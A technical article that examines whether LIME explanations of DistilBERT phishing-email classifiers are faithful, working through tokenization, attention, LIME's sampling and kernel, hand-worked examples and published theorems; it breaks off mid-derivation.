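# Are LIME explanations of a transformer's phishing verdicts faithful?

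## Phishing classifiers and what it means to explain a verdict

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, an employer or another trusted party to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) draws on 3.8 million phishing emails, collected with the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, over the 13 months to June 2026. Phishing emails are too numerous to sort by hand, so email services use classifiers, programs that label each email "phishing" or "legitimate", usually with a probability attached.

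Many classifiers in the research literature are transformers, the same type of neural network that chatbots use, but much smaller. They are usually built from BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, or its descendants DistilBERT and RoBERTa. For example, Htet Kyaw, Gutierrez and Ghobakhlou, who are building a detector for text, headers, links and attachments, tested BERT, DistilBERT and two versions of a newer relative, DeBERTa, against older methods.

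These networks return a verdict without a reason, so developers often add an explanation using LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. The linear model gives each word in the email a word weight, which is positive if the word pushes the verdict towards "phishing" and negative if it pushes the verdict away. Weights that look sensible may not correctly describe what the verdict is based on.

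One email that Sajad (2025) used to compare explanation methods in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* reads in full: "Our security team detected unauthorized actions linked to your account ..." The 26-word email has no link or attachment. Sajad trained two DistilBERT classifiers, an ordinary one and one hardened against misspellings and other small disturbances, and both put the probability of phishing at 0.99.

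### From the email to a probability

Sajad's program first converts the text to lower case. A tokenizer then splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A common word such as "account" is one entry, but the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. Sajad's results, for example, include scores for "es" and "cala", which are pieces of "escalation". The tokenizer also puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of the text.

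The tokenizer drops any text beyond a maximum sequence length. Sajad set this limit at 256 tokens, and *An Explainable Transformer-based Model for Phishing Email Detection* (Uddin and Sarker, 2024) set it at 512. The example email fits easily, but in a long email, a request for bank details near the bottom may never reach the network and so can't affect the verdict. If an explanation method deletes enough words near the top, however, text from the bottom moves up within the limit. The method can then give weight to words that played no part in the original verdict.

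Each remaining token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token and another for its position. DistilBERT passes these vectors through six layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between positions. Every position t yields a query vector qₜ, a key vector kₜ and a value vector vₜ, all computed from its current vector with matrices that training has set. The share of attention that position t gives to position u is

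a(t,u) = exp(qₜ·kᵤ/√d) / Σₛ exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all positions s. Position t then takes the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares, and after one more matrix multiplication adds the result to its own vector. Twelve such attention heads run side by side in each layer. A small feed-forward network follows and transforms each position's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, give the equations in full. What matters here is the mixing. After a single layer, the vector at "account" already carries traces of "your" and "unauthorized".

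When the last layer has finished, the classification head takes only the vector at the CLS position, where information from the whole email has collected. It turns that vector into two scores, zₚ for phishing and zₗ for legitimate, and the softmax function turns the scores into a probability:

p(phishing) = exp(zₚ) / (exp(zₚ) + exp(zₗ))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. At a probability of 0.99, the gap is about 4.6, and widening it by 1 raises the probability only to 0.996, whereas the same change at 0.50 raises it to 0.73. When the probability is already near 0 or 1, a word can therefore shift the scores a good deal but barely change the probability, which is what LIME normally works with.

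RoBERTa works the same way but uses a different tokenizer. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been substantially undertrained, and they retrained it with better settings.

The network learns its parameters, the numbers in its matrices, in two rounds of training. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the tokens in text from books and Wikipedia and trained BERT to predict them from the words on both sides. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used distillation, training a network with half of BERT's layers to reproduce BERT's output probabilities. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a task. The developer adds the classification head, feeds in labelled emails and adjusts all the parameters, old and new, in small steps that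 bring the output closer to the labels. Sajad fine-tuned on about 13,000 emails, in three to six passes.

The owner of the finished classifier can inspect every parameter and still not learn why the example email scored 0.99. In a logistic regression on word counts, an older design, "urgent" has one coefficient, which is its contribution. DistilBERT has no such number, because the effect of "confirm" runs through 72 attention heads, whose attention weights depend on all the other words in the email, and through nonlinear steps in every layer. Labelling individual neurons does not help much either, because many are what Barez and colleagues call polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several concepts with no evident connection.

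### Faithful and plausible

Word attribution scores the words in an email rather than the model's parameters. For the ordinary classifier, Sajad's LIME run ranked "your" first at +0.0542, followed by "identity" at +0.0352 and "unauthorized" at +0.0280. Among the ten largest weights, those for "to", "actions", "team" and "termination" were negative. An analyst would accept "identity" and "unauthorized" as signs of phishing, but "termination" is harder to accept as evidence that the email is legitimate, because the email threatens termination.

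That reaction concerns plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The negative weight on "termination" may correctly describe this classifier, while the reassuring weight on "identity" may be an artifact of LIME's fit.

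Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighted tokens played no part in the model's outputs.

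Plausibility can easily affect the choice of explanation method. Sajad computed attributions with LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but passed only LIME's to a language model that writes a short explanation for the user. This was partly because LIME's scores were more concentrated and agreed well with intuitive signs of phishing. That is a sensible way to get readable text, but it isn't evidence that LIME describes the classifier better than the other two methods. Sajad also acknowledges that all three methods give approximations and no direct insight into the decision process.

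An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful method. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. LIME might then be good enough for short threatening emails but poor for long newsletters.

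### What "the true basis" can refer to

Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a network's reasoning process is, but they do not settle the question. Someone who asks for the true basis of the 0.99 could be asking about the email, the network or the training data. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) divide attribution research along the same lines and put LIME with the methods that score parts of the input.

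Explaining a verdict in terms of the email means identifying which changes to the text would change the classifier's output. Anyone with access to the classifier can test a particular change by making it, running the classifier again and comparing the outputs. The example has 24 distinct words, so there are 2²⁴ ways, nearly 17 million, to keep some and delete the rest. A table with the probability for each would fully answer the question for deletions, but not for rewording, such as replacing "30 minutes" with "30 days".

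LIME compresses that table into one weight per word, and how much information this loses depends on how the words interact. Suppose a classifier returned 0.99 when "confirm" and "identity" both appeared and 0.10 otherwise. Deleting either word would lower the score by 0.89, and so would deleting both, but two separate weights of 0.89 would predict a drop of 1.78. No pair of weights fits all four cases. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "linearity assumption" for the premise that parts of the input contribute independently, and they consider the criticism of it justified.

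Explaining what the network computes internally is a different task. It requires identifying which attention heads moved what information, what the intermediate vectors represented and how they led to the two scores. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour can implement radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle ones. Because LIME only submits texts and records probabilities, it would return the same weights for both models if given the same altered copies, and could not show how their computations differ. Yet some tests of faithfulness assume that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, a premise Jacovi and Goldberg set out as the model assumption. If Barez and colleagues are right, a close match with the classifier's outputs cannot establish that an explanation matches its computation.

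Research on a classifier's internal computation does not produce a tidy list of words. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each token's 768-number vector at one layer from only 8 of 6,144 learned features. One feature responds to sports statistics and accompanies correct "Sports" verdicts. Other features had no clear meaning, and some of the five doctoral students who tried the paper's tool doubted the features' quality. Even a feature with a clear meaning may accompany a verdict without causing it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the feature and see how the output responds.

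The regularity that the network learned from its training data can also explain a verdict. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of held-out texts, but LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", which has no connection with either subject. Word counts in the training set confirmed the suspicion raised by LIME: "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the subject.

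Phishing collections can cause the same problem. According to *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), researchers often take benign emails from the Enron archive, the internal mail of a single energy company, while other collections contain only malicious messages. The sample Uddin and Sarker print from their dataset includes Enron notes about gas deliveries in 2000 and 2001, all labeled "safe". Their dataset is very probably the same as Sajad's, since both have 18,650 emails in the same proportions. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) studied six email collections and list learning such artifacts as one of three ways phishing detectors fail across datasets.

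This may explain the weight of +0.0542 on "your". Notes about gas volumes rarely need to address the reader, while phishing emails constantly do, so the word could separate the two halves of the dataset without being a sign of fraud. The weight alone can't confirm or rule out this guess. Counting how often the word appears in each half would help test it, as would running the classifier on legitimate emails that contain it.

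LIME can only divide the credit for a verdict among an email's words, so it cannot attribute the verdict to a property of the whole email, such as tone. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) traces a detector's errors to a stylistically narrow training set. The model had learned to rely so heavily on a stylistic rule that it missed phishing written in a professional tone. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for images, where no choice of highlighted patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro".

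At best, a LIME word weight measures how the classifier's output depends on the email, and only for the kinds of deletions LIME tries. It may suggest something about the training data, but that still has to be checked. It can't distinguish between internal mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

Two parties may want LIME's weights to mislead. The email's sender can reword the message but cannot access the model's internals. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) treats this kind of attacker as the most realistic threat to a deployed filter. The classifier's owner controls the network, the explanation software and what users see, and may want the explanations to give respectable reasons instead of the true ones.

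## How LIME builds an explanation of one email

Ribeiro and colleagues had LIME rely only on a classifier's output probabilities so that it would work with any classifier, including ones nobody had invented yet. They define an explanation as the model g, out of a family of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier and f(x) is its probability of phishing for a text x. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f on texts similar to the email, and π sets how much each of those texts counts. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For decision trees, Ω could be the depth of the tree. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and set Ω to zero if the model uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more, so it acts as a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

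The selected g is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the word weights. This definition does not specify which texts count as similar to the email or how many to try. The standard Python package, also called LIME, has default settings for both.

### Masked emails and how much they count

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the LIME package processes a text. It first lists the d distinct words. Sajad's example email has 24 distinct words, with "to" and "your" counted once each although they occur twice. To make a masked email, the package picks a whole number s from 1 to d, each equally likely, then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. With s = 12, a masked copy of Sajad's email might read "security unauthorized linked your account. confirm your 30 may in legal escalation termination." DistilBERT's training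 emails looked nothing like this, which may affect its verdict.

The classifier receives the masked text, but the surrogate receives a row of 24 numbers, where zⱼ is 1 if word j is still there and 0 if it has been removed. By default, the package produces 5,000 texts, including the unaltered email, and records the classifier's probability for each, so explaining one verdict takes 5,000 runs of the transformer. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

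Because every value of s is equally likely, the average masked copy of this email is missing about half its words. Only around 208 of the 5,000 copies are missing exactly one word, or about nine for each of the 24 words. LIME therefore has little direct evidence of what happens when only one word is removed, and most of its estimate comes from copies missing many more.

The kernel is meant to correct for that by giving less weight to masked emails that are far from the original. The package measures distance as cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. Between the full email (all ones) and a masked copy with s words missing, it comes to

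D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

and the copy's weight in the fit is

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

where ν is the kernel width. The default is ν = 0.25. In the code the setting is 25, because the package multiplies distances by 100. Ribeiro and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), which is the same function with σ² = 2ν².

For the 24-word email, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.996, a copy missing 12 gets 0.50, and a copy missing 18 still gets 0.14. The default neighbourhood is therefore not very local, since a copy missing half its words has half the influence of the original. The weight also depends only on how many words are missing. A copy without "confirm" and "identity" gets the same weight as one without "in" and "and", although a reader would say losing the first pair changes the message far more. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν, even though the choice can change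 the word weights.

### The fit

The surrogate predicts the probability for a masked email as

g(z) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ

where βⱼ is the weight of word j and β₀, the intercept, is the prediction when every word has gone. The package chooses these numbers by weighted ridge regression, minimising

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where yᵢ is the classifier's probability for masked email i. The second sum pulls the weights towards zero. With λ = 1, the default, and thousands of masked emails, Mardaoui and Garreau regard its effect as small enough to ignore.

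The last step limits the explanation to K words, 10 by default. If K is larger than 6, the package fits weights for all the words and keeps the words with the largest weights, positive or negative. If K is 6 or less, it selects words one at a time. The 2016 paper instead selected words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then refitted the weights of the selected words. The package also refits the weights using only the selected words, so the weights a user sees depend on how many words the developer chose to show.

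### A three-word email by hand

Suppose the full text of an email is "confirm your identity". There are eight ways to keep or delete its three words. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the number of copies is the average for a run with the default settings.

| Text submitted | Words missing | Copies in 5,000 | Probability of phishing | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confirm your identity | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
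| your identity | 1 | 555 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| confirm identity | 1 | 555 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| confirm your | 1 | 555 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| confirm | 2 | 555 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| your | 2 | 555 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| identity | 2 | 555 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| (empty) | 3 | 1,666 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

The unaltered email has the highest kernel weight but appears only once. The empty text makes up a third of the sample but has almost no kernel weight. Together they account for about 0.1 per cent of the total weight, so a hand calculation can leave them out, along with the ridge penalty. The other six texts occur equally often.

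In general the solution takes a matrix inversion, but here the symmetry of the six texts reduces it to one line. Let A be the average probability with one word missing, (0.30 + 0.96 + 0.54)/3 = 0.60, and B the average with two missing, (0.30 + 0.06 + 0.12)/3 = 0.16. Let p₋ⱼ be the probability when only word j is missing and pⱼ the probability when only word j is left. Then

βⱼ = (A − B) + 0.76 (A − p₋ⱼ) + 0.24 (pⱼ − B)

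The first term is what an extra word adds on average, whichever word it is. The second is positive for a word whose removal lowers the probability more than average, and the third for a word that scores above average on its own. The results are:

- confirm: 0.44 + 0.76 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.14 = 0.70
- your: 0.44 − 0.76 × 0.36 − 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.14
- identity: 0.44 + 0.76 × 0.06 − 0.24 × 0.04 = 0.48

The intercept is 2B − A = −0.28. Putting back the two omitted texts and the penalty changes each word weight by less than 0.01.

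The ranking is sensible, and the weights for "confirm" and "identity" are close to the drops in the classifier's probability when either word alone is deleted from the email (0.69 and 0.45). The weight for "your" is 0.14, but deleting it from the full email lowers the probability by only 0.03. LIME gives it a larger weight because "your" matters more when another word is already missing. It raises the probability by 0.18 when added to "identity" and by 0.24 when added to "confirm". Someone who read +0.14 as the effect of "your" on this verdict would overestimate it almost fivefold.

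For the complete email, the surrogate predicts −0.28 + 0.70 + 0.14 + 0.48 = 1.04, which is too high to be a probability. Because the surrogate is linear, its predictions can exceed 1, unlike the classifier's.

The usual measure of how well the surrogate imitates the classifier, its local fidelity, is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))² / Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the weighted average of the classifier's probabilities. It is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a surrogate no better than predicting the average every time. Here it is 0.93. That is a close fit by most standards, and it did not prevent the error on "your".

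The limit K also affects the weights. If the developer shows only the top word, the second fit has to fit all the probabilities using "confirm" alone, and the word's weight falls from 0.70 to 0.47, even though the classifier and its outputs are the same.

### What the weights are measured in

The package fits the surrogate to probabilities, so a word's weight is a change in probability. Sajad's weight of +0.0542 for "your", the largest in that email, means that the surrogate's output is about five percentage points higher when both occurrences of the word are present than when both are removed. According to the surrogate, then, no single word contributed much to the 0.99.

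Some programs that offer LIME don't work on this scale. Interpreto, a newer library, fits the surrogate to the classifier's raw scores by default. It uses 100 altered copies instead of 5,000, and gives each word a 50 per cent chance of being altered instead of drawing a number of words to delete. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* explains a decision tree's verdict on the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In the altered copies shown there, the probability of spam is 0.99 when "channel!" is present and 0.17 when it is absent. The word's weight is 6.18, which is too large to be a change in probability and is probably on a log-odds scale. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, found so many adaptations of the method that they built a website to keep track of them. The words "used LIME" therefore don't fully specify a paper's method.

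The same chapter shows LIME's explanation for a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy". All the weights shown are zero, because the tree's verdict stays the same whichever word LIME removes. An email service could easily get the same result for legitimate mail, where the classifier may have found no sign of phishing in any word.

### Word order, links and headers

The surrogate's inputs record only whether each word is present. LIME never moves a word, so its explanation can't show whether word order affects the classifier's output. By default, LIME also gives all occurrences of a repeated word a single weight. According to the documentation for ELI5, another explanation library, a surrogate of this kind may be too weak for a classifier that uses a word at the beginning of a document but not at the end.

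The LIME package has a setting that treats each occurrence of a word as a separate feature and replaces it with a placeholder instead of deleting it. Its documentation advises using this setting only if the classifier uses word order. DistilBERT does, so by the package's own advice the default is the wrong choice for most of the phishing detectors discussed here. ferret, a toolkit for explaining transformers, runs LIME on separate positions and fills the gaps with mask tokens. However, more features make the weights noisier and, as ELI5's documentation notes, may require more samples. Even then, the surrogate can show that the first "your" matters more than the second, but it has no data on what happens when words change places.

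By default, the LIME package splits text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, which breaks links into pieces. The address "https://secure-login.example/verify" becomes five words, "https", "secure", "login", "example" and "verify", each with its own weight. If "login" also occurs in the body of the email, both occurrences share one weight, and the explanation can't show whether the link or the sentence affected the verdict. The package doesn't count punctuation as words, so it leaves exclamation marks in place in every masked email and can't detect a classifier's reliance on them.

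If the developer passes only the body of the email to the classifier, headers such as the sender's address can't affect the verdict, and the explanation should leave them out. But detectors like the one Htet Kyaw and colleagues are building also take in headers and attachments. If the developer explains such a detector by masking only the body text, the other inputs stay constant in all 5,000 copies. Their influence ends up in the intercept, which a list of word weights doesn't include, so the explanation attributes the verdict to words, even though a forged sender address may have largely decided it. The developer can fix this by making the sender's domain, the link and the attachment type into features that LIME can switch off like words.

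### The evidence from 2016

To test whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher needs to know which words the classifier actually used. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore trained two types of model that reveal this, sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. They restricted the training so that neither type used more than 10 words for any review. They then used LIME to list 10 words per review, with 15,000 masked copies of each, and measured what share of the words the model had used appeared in the list. The average was above 90 per cent for both types of model and both sets of reviews.

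A simpler method, which removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes, did much worse than LIME on the decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that changing one word at a time often has no effect on a tree's prediction. This is a good reason to delete many words at once, as LIME does. It should apply to transformers too, since an email with several threatening phrases may still score 0.99 after losing any one of them.

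Still, the 90 per cent result has limits. It measures recall, the share of the words a model used that appear in the explanation. Recall ignores the size and sign of each weight, so "your" in the three-word example would have passed. The models also based their decisions on counts of individual words, which suits a surrogate built on the presence of words, and Ribeiro and colleagues used three times the package's current default number of samples. The test did not include a transformer, and could not have, because nobody has a list of the words that a transformer actually uses.

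In another experiment, which did not need such a list, they marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether a classifier's prediction changed when those words were removed. A simulated user had to guess from the explanation alone whether it would change. LIME beat three other methods on every classifier they tried, including a random forest of 1,000 trees that used averaged word vectors. That forest is the paper's closest match to a modern text classifier, although averaging discards word order, which a transformer uses.

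Mardaoui and Garreau later proved how LIME behaves on some simple models. One of these models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. Given enough masked copies, LIME assigns large weights to these three words and weights near zero to the rest. For a linear model based on word frequencies, each weight is about 1.36 times the word's actual contribution to the score, so the words are still ranked correctly. They leave more complex models to future work.

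The remaining experiments in the 2016 paper test what people do with explanations. In one, workers recruited online compared the atheism-or-Christianity classifier that relied on "Posting" with a version trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words. The first was more accurate on the held-out texts (94.0 against 88.6 per cent), but the second was more accurate on a new collection of web pages (69.0 against 57.3 per cent). Most workers who saw LIME's explanations correctly chose the second. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning deleted words they thought irrelevant. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes per classifier and considerably improved accuracy on the web pages.

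In the best-known LIME experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to recognise snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the image regions LIME highlighted.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
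|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This experiment is good evidence that a correct explanation can expose a shortcut, which a phishing team would want if its detector had learned to recognise Enron's office mail. But the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew that the highlighted snow was the right answer. The experiment can't show how often LIME finds a shortcut nobody knows about, or how the students would have reacted to a convincing but wrong explanation. The students also saw the same ten pictures twice, so some of the change may have come from seeing them again.

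Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. More samples would not help in that case, because even the best possible set of word weights would be wrong. They proposed using the masked copies to estimate how well the surrogate fits, and showing that estimate to the user. The LIME package computes R² for every explanation, but its standard display of words and coloured bars leaves it out, so a phishing analyst will see it only if the developer adds it.

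## What the word weights reveal about the transformer's computation

LIME picks its masked emails at random, so two runs on the same email give slightly different word weights. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of masked emails grows, the weights settle on fixed values, which depend on the classifier, the email and the kernel width. Using more masked emails therefore reduces the random variation between runs, but it can't make the explanation faithful if the limits themselves are an inaccurate description of the classifier.

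### What the weights converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau stated their result for classifiers that work on word frequencies. The argument only needs outputs that stay within fixed bounds, so it covers a transformer's probabilities too. For an email with many distinct words, their formula for the limit simplifies to roughly

βⱼ = E[π(t) · t(1 − t) · Δⱼ] / E[π(t) · t(1 − t)]

Here t is the share of words kept in a masked email, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and E is the average over masked emails. Δⱼ is how much putting word j back into a masked email raises the classifier's output. The kernel weight at the default width is π(t) = exp(−8(1 − √t)²).

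A word weight is an average of the word's effects across many copies of the email with some words removed. The factor t(1 − t) arises because LIME estimates a word's effect only by comparing copies that contain it with copies that don't, and these two groups are closest in size when about half the words remain. With both factors applied, the average copy keeps 63 per cent of its words, whereas the user received the full email.

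The limit is also linear in the classifier. If one classifier's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its word weights are the sums of theirs, and Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this on a pair of random forests. This makes it possible to work out the weights for a complicated rule from simple parts. Their rule for restaurant reviews, which returns 1 for "food" or for "about" together with "everything", can be written as

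z(food) + z(about)·z(everything) − z(food)·z(about)·z(everything)

where each z is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. At the default width, LIME gives a lone word its full 1, each word in a product of two about 0.63, and each word in a product of three about 0.43. "Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, and the other two get 0.63 − 0.43 = 0.20 each. In 100 runs of LIME on a review with 35 distinct words, the weights clustered around the values that the theory predicts.

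Mardaoui and Garreau count this as a success, and LIME gives the most weight to the word that the rule checks first. But the review contains all three words, so deleting any one of them, including "food", leaves the output at 1. None of the three weights therefore describes the effect of deleting one word from this review.

The factor of 1.36 for linear models comes from a scaling step. In a linear model, a word contributes its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, which measures how often the word occurs in a text, adjusted for how rare it is in the whole collection. The program scales each text's TF-IDF values so that their squares sum to 1, so when LIME deletes words from a copy of the text, the values of the remaining words rise. The average increase is a factor of 1.22 in copies that contain a given word and 1.15 in copies that contain two given words, and the limit is 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15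 = 1.36. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a text that no single word dominates, but experiments at the default width agreed with it well. It doesn't cover a logistic regression's probability, which isn't linear in the word values.

Words that the classifier ignores should get no weight. Mardaoui and Garreau note that the version of LIME for tables of data provably gives exactly zero weight to a variable the model never uses, but they couldn't prove the same for text. The guarantee for tables also doesn't cover a variable that the model uses for only some rows. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes a model with such a variable, and LIME gave the variable weight in rows where the model didn't use it.

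### One layer of attention

Restaurant rules and linear models are a long way from DistilBERT. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, came closer by working out LIME's limit for a small attention network that classifies film reviews. The network has a single layer with K attention heads. Each head averages the value vectors of all positions, weighted by the attention that the CLS position pays them, and a final linear step turns the result into a score. A positive score means a positive review. LIME replaces each word it removes with a placeholder for unknown words. The weight of word j is then approximately

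βⱼ = (1/K) Σᵢ wᵢ · [aᵢ(j)·vᵢ(j) − aᵢ(h)·vᵢ(h)]

where aᵢ(j) is the attention that head i pays to the word, vᵢ(j) is the word's value vector, h stands for the placeholder in the same position, and wᵢ is the final linear step for that head. In words, the weight is what the word contributes to the score, attention times value, minus what the placeholder would contribute in its place.

Lopardo and colleagues print this formula with an extra factor of 3/2, which appears to be a mistake. If every position gets equal attention, the network is an exact sum of contributions from its words, and LIME must return those contributions unchanged, not multiplied by 3/2. Their proof assumes that every number of deletions is equally likely among copies that still contain word j, but copies with fewer deletions are more likely to contain it. Correcting this changes 3/2 to 1 and doesn't affect the rankings.

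For this network, LIME's weights reflect part of the actual computation. They also explain the score better than attention shares alone, which some researchers use as explanations. If a word gets a lot of attention but its value vector has no effect on the final step, the word adds nothing to the score, and LIME's weight reflects that. Attention shares are also never negative, whereas LIME gives "questionable" a strong negative weight in the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable", where the average attention is highest on "popular". However, the subtraction gives a weight near zero to any word that contributes about as much as the placeholder, so the choice of placeholder matters.

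The formula has no interactions between words, which is odd. Attention shares add up to 1, so removing one word should change every other word's share. The proof avoids this by assuming that the network has many more positions than the text has words. Padding fills the empty positions and also receives attention, so replacing a few words with placeholders barely changes the other words' shares. Standard implementations of BERT and DistilBERT exclude padding from attention, which is then divided only among the words and a few special tokens, so the assumption fails.

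The network also lacks most of what makes DistilBERT hard to explain, since it has one layer instead of six and no feed-forward networks. The result applies to the raw score, whereas the LIME package normally works with the probability. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could accumulate across layers in deeper networks.

They ran one test on a deeper network, with six layers and six heads, which classified 82.22 per cent of reviews correctly. For one negative review, they compared LIME's weights with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 using the weights' absolute values. This suggests that words with more first-layer attention tend to get weights of larger magnitude. But the test covers a single document, and their formula involves more than attention, so this result doesn't show that the formula holds for deeper networks. In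 a talk of the same title, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) still listed more layers, non-linear steps and skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, as future work.

Uddin and Sarker present LIME's weights as showing how their fine-tuned DistilBERT arrives at a prediction. No theorem supports that claim for this kind of network, and one theorem suggests the opposite.

### Why transformers don't add up their words

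Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer without position information can't compute a sum of word scores, except in trivial cases. This holds even on the log-odds scale, before the softmax function converts the result into a probability. The proof uses a text that repeats one word. All its value vectors are identical, so their average is the same whether the word appears once or ten times, while a sum of word scores would change with each repetition. Adding layers doesn't help, because each layer receives and outputs identical vectors.

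Real transformers have position information and could in principle use it to undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to do this. They tested the claim by training networks on artificial texts whose log-odds were an exact sum of word scores, then feeding each network the word "perfect" repeated more and more times. A small conventional neural network followed the rising score well, while the transformers returned nearly the same value every time.

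The theorem doesn't prove that any particular LIME explanation is wrong, because it is about all possible texts. LIME only has to find a sum that fits the masked copies of one email well, and if the email has no repeated words, those copies never include the texts used in the proof. In a more relevant experiment, on real reviews, Leemann and colleagues removed up to 10 random tokens and used each explanation to predict how the output would change. They compared LIME and other methods with their own surrogate, SLALOM, which gives every token a value and an importance. SLALOM's log-odds are the average of the values weighted by importance, which is how attention combines them. Its mean squared error was up to 70 per cent below that of the next best method, and LIME was one of several methods that did about equally badly.

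LIME did much better in a test of only how it ranked the words. On DistilBERT it scored 0.027, where lower is better, compared with 0.024 to 0.028 for the versions of SLALOM and 0.495 for Integrated Gradients. This suggests that, for DistilBERT, LIME often finds the right words but gets the size of their effects wrong. On GPT-2, LIME's score of 0.230 was clearly worse than SLALOM's 0.050 to 0.089.

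SLALOM's formula also shows what kind of interaction attention produces. As an invented example, suppose an email has nine ordinary words, each with value −2 and importance 1, and some threatening words, each with value 6 and importance 9.

| Threatening words | Log-odds | Probability of phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.98 |

The first threatening word raises the probability by 0.76, the second by 0.08 and the third by 0.02. Once one such word dominates the average, the others add little. Any of the three alone would have produced most of the increase, and a phishing email usually contains several such words.

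### Both words or either word

Suppose one simplified classifier flags an email only if it contains both "confirm" and "identity", while another flags an email if it contains either word. Both flag an email that contains the two words, but deleting "confirm" changes only the first classifier's verdict. A faithful LIME explanation should show this difference.

Under the first rule, putting "confirm" back into a masked email changes the output only if "identity" is still there. The chance of that is t, the share of words kept, so the average effect becomes

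β = E[π(t) · t²(1 − t)] / E[π(t) · t(1 − t)]

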